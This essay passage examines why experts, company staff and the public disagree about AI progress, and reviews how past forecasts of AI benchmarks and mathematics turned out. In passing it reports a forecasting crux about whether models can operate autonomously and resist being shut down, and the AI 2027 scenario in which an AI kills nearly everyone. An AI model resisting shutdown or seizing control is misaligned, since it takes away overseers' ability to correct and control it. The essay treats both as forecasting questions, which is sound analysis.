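Sceptics and builders can interpret the same chart differently. *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* (Romero, 2026) discusses a chart in which Anthropic compared the share of job tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the share for which people used them. In computing and mathematical jobs, the figures were 94% and 33%. Anthropic expected use to grow until it reached the theoretical share. Romero thought the gap could equally show that the theoretical figure overstated what models do in real work.

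These are individual cases, and someone could have picked them to fit the thesis. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, offer broader evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. On many questions they asked each expert for a range as well as a best guess. They turned each answer into a probability distribution, combined the distributions, and split the total variance into two parts:

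total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their average forecasts

The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%. Two forecasters would produce about the same split if one expected 10%, the other expected 30%, and each had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of their own variances and the variance between their forecasts would both be 100. If the panel had consisted of two camps that were each certain, nearly all the variation would have come from disagreement between experts.

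So the typical expert on the panel is unsure, which public debate rarely conveys. Occupation made little difference, as computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts. In their written reasons, some experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One thought progress since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense". The variance figures describe forecasts, so they can't show whether the experts accepted the same test results, but these comments suggest that many did.

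### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

The best-known evidence for the thesis comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what US adults and Anthropic's staff expect from AI. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll the same month. The two groups' answers were much closer on AI's present abilities than on its future. TecnoAndroid's Italian report on the study, *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, gives the answers about present abilities.

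| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never manage a given task (range across tasks) | 19–40% | 2% at most |

The two groups also reasoned alike about the consequences. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups mainly differ over how quickly the technology will improve.

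But the agreement about the present is weaker than it looks. If a quarter of each group thinks today's AI can carry out a study, many others in the same group presumably think it can't, so people within each group disagree about a fact even though the group averages are similar. Percentages like these also don't show how sure each person is. If everyone in one group thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 55% likely and everyone in another thought it was 45% likely, a yes-or-no question could split the groups 100% to 0%. The gap between 91% and 39% may therefore exaggerate how far apart typical members are.

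The cause of the gap is unclear. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained it, staff would also rate present AI more highly than the public does. That is a reasonable objection, but staff who watch one model replace another may learn more about the pace of improvement than about the current model. Familiarity could explain part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to try it and to apply for a job at Anthropic. Public expectations may be changing too. NDTV reports that 44% of people in a September poll expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

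### Disputes over facts, words and values

Some public arguments are about facts. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, the journalist Jesse Singal answers people who objected to his charge that parts of the political left are in denial about AI. One of them, the writer Freddie deBoer, replied that work on protein folding had hit a massive wall, that the promised productivity gains were nowhere in the data, and that even enthusiasts now admitted the scaling laws were broken. (Scaling laws are formulas that predict how models improve with more data and computing power.) Someone who disputes these claims disagrees with deBoer about facts, so an evaluator should look them up before asking anyone for a probability.

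Singal's exchange with another critic, Osita Nwanevu, centred on the word "think". Nwanevu thought it mattered whether language models can "actually think". Singal asked which definition Nwanevu meant, and Nwanevu replied that there was no specific one, and that this was why the philosophical debate was important.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was probably about the word. Otherwise, they can argue about what remains. Chalmers borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People can argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they can agree that he passes to its north,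 east, south and west and never gets behind it. Once they have agreed on that, they have nothing left to settle. The test is less decisive for very basic words, such as "conscious", because people may find no simpler words to replace them.

Nwanevu and Singal would still disagree without the word "think". Nwanevu asked whether a model can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal replied that what matters is how many tasks a system does as well as a paid person, whatever happens inside it, though he granted that doing a job takes more than doing its tasks. They disagree about whether knowing how a model works helps to predict which jobs it can take over. Researchers could test this by asking two groups to predict how well models will do in whole jobs, giving one group only task scores and the other both task scores and evidence about the models' inner workings.

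People can also agree on probabilities but disagree about what deserves attention. Prospect magazine quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that rules built around "a future fantasy" will distract governments from the technology already in use. His warning is partly a judgement about priorities, which no benchmark could refute.

Emily Bender, whose octopus argument was about meaning, also objects to how the news presents expertise. She told Prospect that reporters need many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. The magazine adds that reporters are credulous towards industry figures and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". On this view, arguing over probabilities concedes too much, because the companies chose the question. Bender is right that the choice of experts affects which claims get tested. But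 a complaint about framing can also contain a forecast. Calling powerful future systems a fantasy is partly a claim about how likely they are, so it is fair to ask anyone who does so for a probability.

Much of the disagreement among people who know the field and have read the same results is about how confident to be. Arguments in the press more often also involve disputed facts and undefined words, so an evaluator has to check for these first.

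### What happened when opponents worked together

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether long, careful discussion can bring the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The project was about this risk rather than about what AI can do.

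The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and two experts in the subject. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

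The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small shift came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release as a reason.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. They concentrated on questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, would find that models could operate autonomously, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

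For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. In the institute's example of such a question, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% gives another event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%.

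Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why so little changed. In the institute's research, both experts and superforecasters put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

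These differences came from different starting assumptions. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics distrusted. One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

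The two sides were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and more outcomes. Asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of the original gap was therefore about timing and what counts as a catastrophe.

The experiment supports the idea that people can understand each other's evidence and still hold very different probabilities, but it is weak evidence about disputes over what models can do. The institute chose people because they disagreed, and asked them about an event that may never happen and that nobody can test in advance. It is much easier to settle whether a named model can finish a set of tasks by next June, so a good crux for that question could change people's probabilities more.

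### Why confidence differs

One reason they disagree is that builders have seen systems that others have not. Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the expectations survey. It also quotes the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, as saying that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI.

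Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, gives a figure of 31 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for one 36-hour research run at a leading company. A customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get through about 3 million in the same time. Parekh also relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release. These employees have evidence that an outsider who has tried only public models lacks.

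But people who have seen a model at work can still misjudge what it can do. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they said AI had doubled it by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Insiders' conclusions can also depend on the views of only a few people. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that conclusion relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

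Both sides also have money or reputation at stake. Anthropic sells its models, and high expectations help it raise money. People known for their scepticism may lose readers, invitations and respect if they change their minds. These stakes don't make either side insincere or determine what people will say. A week before joining Anthropic, Carlini published an essay admitting that he had been wrong to doubt language models from 2018 to 2021, but he said that progress might still level off soon.

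People at the same company can disagree too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* points out that they differ over timing and scale, and that both could turn out to be right.

People who hold the same belief can seem to disagree because they would lose different amounts by being wrong. Suppose a bank could spend $1 million protecting itself against a model that may be able to break into its systems, and would lose $50 million if the model could and the bank had done nothing. The protection is worth buying if the chance of a break-in exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A publisher that would gain $1 million by replacing its copy editors with a model that worked, and lose $4 million if the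 model didn't work, should wait until the chance of success exceeds 80%. The bank's security chief and the publisher could both think there was a 40% chance that models can do what their makers say. The bank would then buy the protection and the publisher would keep its copy editors, and a reporter might describe them as a believer and a sceptic.

Something like this happened in the adversarial collaboration. One sceptic said that to their group "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason to set different policies for a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster.

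News coverage then makes the gap look wider than it is, because moderate estimates make poor headlines. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and a quarter said less than 30%. A reporter who quoted one expert from each end would make the panel look split into two camps, even though half of its members gave answers in between.

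### Whether to repeat what executives promise

In *Promises are cheap*, Gary Marcus argues that newspapers should stop passing on executives' predictions with so little scrutiny. He was responding to a Financial Times interview with Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Marcus points out that executives profit when people believe bold predictions and face almost no consequences when the predictions fail. He asks editors to mention the speaker's financial interest and past record, and to consult independent experts more often.

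That seems right, and editors can accept it without assuming that executives are lying. If a speaker would make the same promise whether or not it was likely to come true, the audience learns little from it. Marcus's evidence against Suleyman shows why critics need scrutiny too. Marcus cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, as showing that AI could do only 2.5% of online work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model had reached 41.3%. The older figure fairly described the models people had tested, but it was little help in predicting how long the limit would last.

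Ignoring executives altogether would mean ignoring some of the best-informed people, who know how their unreleased models perform, what those models cost to run and where they fail. It is more sensible to separate what executives have observed from what they predict. "Our new model finished 60 of these 100 tasks last week" is a report of something observed, and the company can let outsiders check it. "It will do most office work within two years" is a forecast, and early access to the model gives them only a limited advantage in making it.

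Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In August 2026 Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). Marcus would presumably agree, though the two men still expect very different things from the next few years.

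### Three questions for a live dispute

An evaluator can sort most disputes by asking both sides three questions, in this order:

1. Which results do you both accept?
2. What do you still disagree about if neither of you may use the disputed word?
3. How likely does each of you think one specific, dated outcome is, and what evidence would change that number?

Imagine that Ana, who runs a biology lab, says AI can't do research, and Ben, who builds AI agents, says it can. The evaluator asks each to list what AI systems have already done, then to mark anything they doubt on the other's list. Ana thinks the model behind the Riemann proof only did calculations for a mathematician. Ben shows her that mathematician's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, guided the early work but wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Ana accepts this. Ben listed the claim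 that his company's agents finish a week of data analysis in an hour, but he crosses it out because his only evidence is colleagues' impressions.

Next, the evaluator bans the word "research", which reveals that Ana meant choosing a question worth a year's work, while Ben meant carrying out a study on a question someone else had supplied. Both think AI is unlikely to choose good questions by the end of 2027. They disagree about the narrower claim that, by that date, a named system given a biological question and a public dataset will, in at least seven of ten attempts, produce a paper that independent reviewers would accept. Ana gives this a 30% chance and Ben gives it 80%.

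Finally, the evaluator looks for evidence that could arrive sooner. Ana and Ben agree on a five-question trial in June 2027. The system passes if reviewers would accept at least three of its papers. Ana and Ben each state how likely they think a pass is and what they would believe after a pass or a fail.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true, before the trial | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
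| Chance that the system passes the trial | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| Chance that the claim is true if it passes | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Chance that the claim is true if it fails | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The evaluator should check that each person's numbers are consistent. Ana's are, because 0.25 × 60 plus 0.75 × 20 is 30, and so are Ben's, because 0.75 × 90 plus 0.25 × 50 is 80. The trial is worth running because it will narrow the gap from 50 points to 30 whatever happens in June. The participants in the adversarial collaboration found nothing nearly as useful, and most real pairs will probably find less useful tests than Ana and Ben did. The remaining 30 points exist because Ana and Ben disagree about how much they can infer about the next ten papers from the five in the trial. Lifland and Erdil disagree about something similar.

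If Ana and Ben had given the same probability and kept arguing, the evaluator would need to ask what each wanted to do in response. Ana might object to training fewer young biologists even if the system passed every trial.

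## Look up how earlier claims of the same kind turned out

Ana and Ben each stated a probability, but neither had to say where it came from. People often base such numbers on the last impressive demonstration or embarrassing failure they saw. It is better to start from how many earlier claims of the same kind came true and how far off the others were.

The record of earlier claims matters because a single piece of evidence about a new model is usually weak. For example, a demonstration with a likelihood ratio of two only doubles the odds that a claim is true. That raises the chance from 10% to 18% if one in ten similar claims held up before, and from 60% to 75% if six in ten did.

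Nobody keeps a record of how most kinds of claims about language models turn out. But since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts of AI test scores and a few events, and graded them as the results came in. Most of those forecasts underestimated AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analyses in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of those questions concerned tests of AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that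 occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000. But a single mistake about how fast models would improve could have caused all four errors, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent errors would be.

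The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

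Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two rules that require no expertise. The no-change rule is to predict that nothing will change, and the trend rule is to predict that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests, since models improved a great deal on all of them.

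The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. A general habit of underestimating new technology therefore can't explain the AI results.

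### Forecasts for 2025

Most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 heard about it from the website's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that the group's median forecasts were mostly close or too low, although one might expect such a group to overshoot.

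| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human expert baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55.0% (71.7% with OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
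| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The biggest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Among the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some had stressed how hard the tasks were without projecting the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins cybersecurity contests might also help attackers and would attract scrutiny. A published score depends on both what a model can do and what its company chooses to publish, so these respondents may have judged the models well but misjudged the companies.

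The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, although its reasons sounded good. The tasks suited reasoning models, companies worked hard to score well on this benchmark, and scores on other benchmarks had tended to climb quickly once they were well above the minimum. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and could not fully explain why scores fell short. Flawed questions probably made up only 5–10% of the test, and the many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. So it would be a mistake to revise every forecast of AI progress upwards automatically.

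*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made more aggressive predictions. It described how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and gave many figures for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later note, covering data up to July 2026, raised this estimate to about 75%.

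At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 12 months after publication would happen after about 18 months, and at 75%, after 16. The scenario had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated, and at 75%, from August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February 2026 they thought the transition would come even later, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

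The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that models could handle grew slightly faster than one version of the authors' model implied, but only two thirds as fast as a curve they had drawn by mistake. The overall result also depended on the method of averaging. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the two authors considered a worse indicator. They were grading their own work, but they published every quantitative prediction with its outcome, so anyone can average them differently.

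*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were somewhat later. Progress could therefore run a little behind the scenario and still match what they expected overall.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's short-term forecasts have often gone out of date within weeks.

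The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in late 2025 of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented on the post that this jump may exaggerate the improvement, because the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best score rose from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose from 20% to at most 53%. The commenter put the net gain at two problems.

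The results on FrontierMath surprised the panel more. Todd, who joined in August 2025, was more optimistic than most panellists but did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40%, already above his forecast for the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September 2026, little more than a year after he joined.

Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview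 of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and within 25 minutes of the other two. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked on track in October.

Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can look almost static until shortly before models master it. Todd says the forecasts made after correcting both mistakes were more accurate.

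Other panellists have also revised their views, but only a little. The institute asked them in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also asked when a majority of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The definition requires AI to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, so missing a benchmark by a year doesn't show that these dates are wrong.

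### Mathematics

The largest recorded forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, researchers surveyed 1,580 people who had presented work at major AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, nearly 28 years before that date.

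Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics that October, using an average of three hours of computing at the level of its Pro product. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a second Millennium Prize problem. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

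Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to see this coming. In July 2025 he forecast "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Davis and Marcus called "pure fantasy". The first Millennium Prize solution came about 14 months after his forecast, so he was roughly right about the date as well as the ability. Davis and Marcus were writing about AI's gold medals at the olympiad, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance three years earlier. The medals were a good reason to distrust any confident view of what AI would not do in mathematics, although they did not show that a Millennium Prize problem was next.

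Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need an original idea, as many people reasonably did at the time. But mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and one success makes up for any number of failed attempts. Few other professions offer both advantages, so the 28-year error is a poor guide to how wrong forecasts for law or nursing will be. Even in mathematics, October's results covered fewer than one in five of the top 500 problems, so a September claim that AI would solve a particular one of them by the end of October would probably have been wrong.

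### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used Steven Pinker's record as a sceptic against him. Alexander had challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience.

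In reply, Alexander listed statements that Pinker had made in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and argued that each time Pinker had thought further improvement implausible. In 2022 the two had joined an exchange about GPT-3. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Davis and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that early models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 had no trouble with the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

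Pinker had already admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家, which drew on a report in The Decoder. But he stands by a broader argument, that intelligence is not one quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that scores on very different tests tend to rise together, and cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores.

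Alexander was right about the arithmetic and Pinker was wrong. The 2023 remark is harder to judge, because Pinker did not say what would have to improve exponentially. Alexander also chose the quotations and had no reason to look for Pinker's successes, so a list like this can show that someone has made mistakes, but not how often.

In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, turned to Alexander's forecasts. He quoted the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone, and noted that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the killing in that ending happens in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will not test it. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without a date. His better forecasts of test scores are little reason to trust that estimate, because the Forecasting Research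 Institute found almost no correlation in its 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Alexander's record justifies some trust in his forecasts of what the next models will do, but neither man's record settles the argument about extinction.

### Company leaders and the revisions of November 2026

Over the 18 months that Todd reviewed, company leaders were closer to the truth than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts or the public. The institute found the leaders far more optimistic than either group, and they have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Todd concludes that they were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

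Their claims therefore often came true late, sometimes taking up to three times as long as predicted. Such a delay can matter a great deal to a customer who has cancelled a contract or stopped hiring in expectation of a new product. Some claims did not come true in the period they named, such as Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Others can't be judged yet. Sam Altman agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that two or three people with AI would run billion-dollar companies within about two and a half years, and thought it could happen sooner. The median forecaster on the panel gave a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, there would be three companies with at most five employees and a value of $10 billion each. That is harder to achieve than what Altman predicted, so the 5% doesn't apply to his claim.

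In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reported that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Before that, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026).

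Many of the month's revisions followed a METR report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, accepted that the danger in 2027 was real but thought that people had revised too far, partly to make up for having moved too little before. He advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate for a single company. Its forecasters have good records, so their revisions are evidence, but nobody can score the new forecasts yet.

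If 2027 passes without such a system, these forecasters should lose some credibility, but much less than sceptics should lose if one arrives. Suppose one person gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic gave a 95% chance to what happened and the other person gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.9 in the sceptic's favour. If it does arrive, the ratio is 10 in the other person's favour. Mowshowitz compares this with the 2016 US election, in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. A Clinton victory would have been only mild evidence against Silver.

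### Starting probabilities

The tournament, the AI Digest survey and the panel provide 11 forecasts of AI test results that can now be scored, excluding the METR forecast for the end of 2026. Eight were clearly too low, two were about right, and one was too high. The pattern is strong, but the questions overlap and share a cause. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. For 11 results with an average correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

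The starting points below involve judgement because no count gives a base rate directly. An evaluator should adjust them as soon as better evidence appears.

**"Models cannot do this."** The records show that models' failures on tests with clear marking tend not to last. If a task has a fixed scoring rule and models have begun to make progress on it, a reasonable starting estimate is a 70% chance that the best models will do it within two years. The estimate should be lower and less certain for tasks that nobody knows how to mark, because the records are almost no help there. The records also don't show how often such a claim was false when it was made, because forecasters predicted future scores.

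**"Models will do this soon."** How to adjust this claim depends on who makes it. If a company leader promises an ability within six months, Todd's rule and the pace of *AI 2027* suggest about a 25% chance that it arrives on time, a 50% chance by nine months and perhaps 85% by 18 months. For a promise made in June 2027, those dates are December 2027, March 2028 and December 2028. Panels of experts and superforecasters have instead expected progress to be slower than it was, so a test score they forecast for a given date is more likely than not to arrive earlier. Neither adjustment has much support for forecasts decades ahead.

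**"Models could never do this."** Tests of models can refute a "never" claim but can't prove one, so every such claim they have settled turned out to be false. Connes's view that the Millennium Prize problems were inaccessible to computers lasted 26 years. The next version of GPT refuted Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic. Some "never" claims are true, though. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Readers can be nearly certain of a claim with a proof like that. A "never" claim supported only by the failures of today's models should be treated as a "cannot" claim, which is likely to be out of date just as soon.

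### How a record can mislead

The choice of questions can create a pattern by itself. Researchers like to ask about benchmarks on which models score well below the maximum, and companies then train models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, has much tidier tasks than real research, with quick feedback and little to do in parallel. Forecasting surveys rarely ask about abilities that are hard to score. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote that AI remained remarkably bad at writing, a weakness that a record made up of benchmarks would not show.

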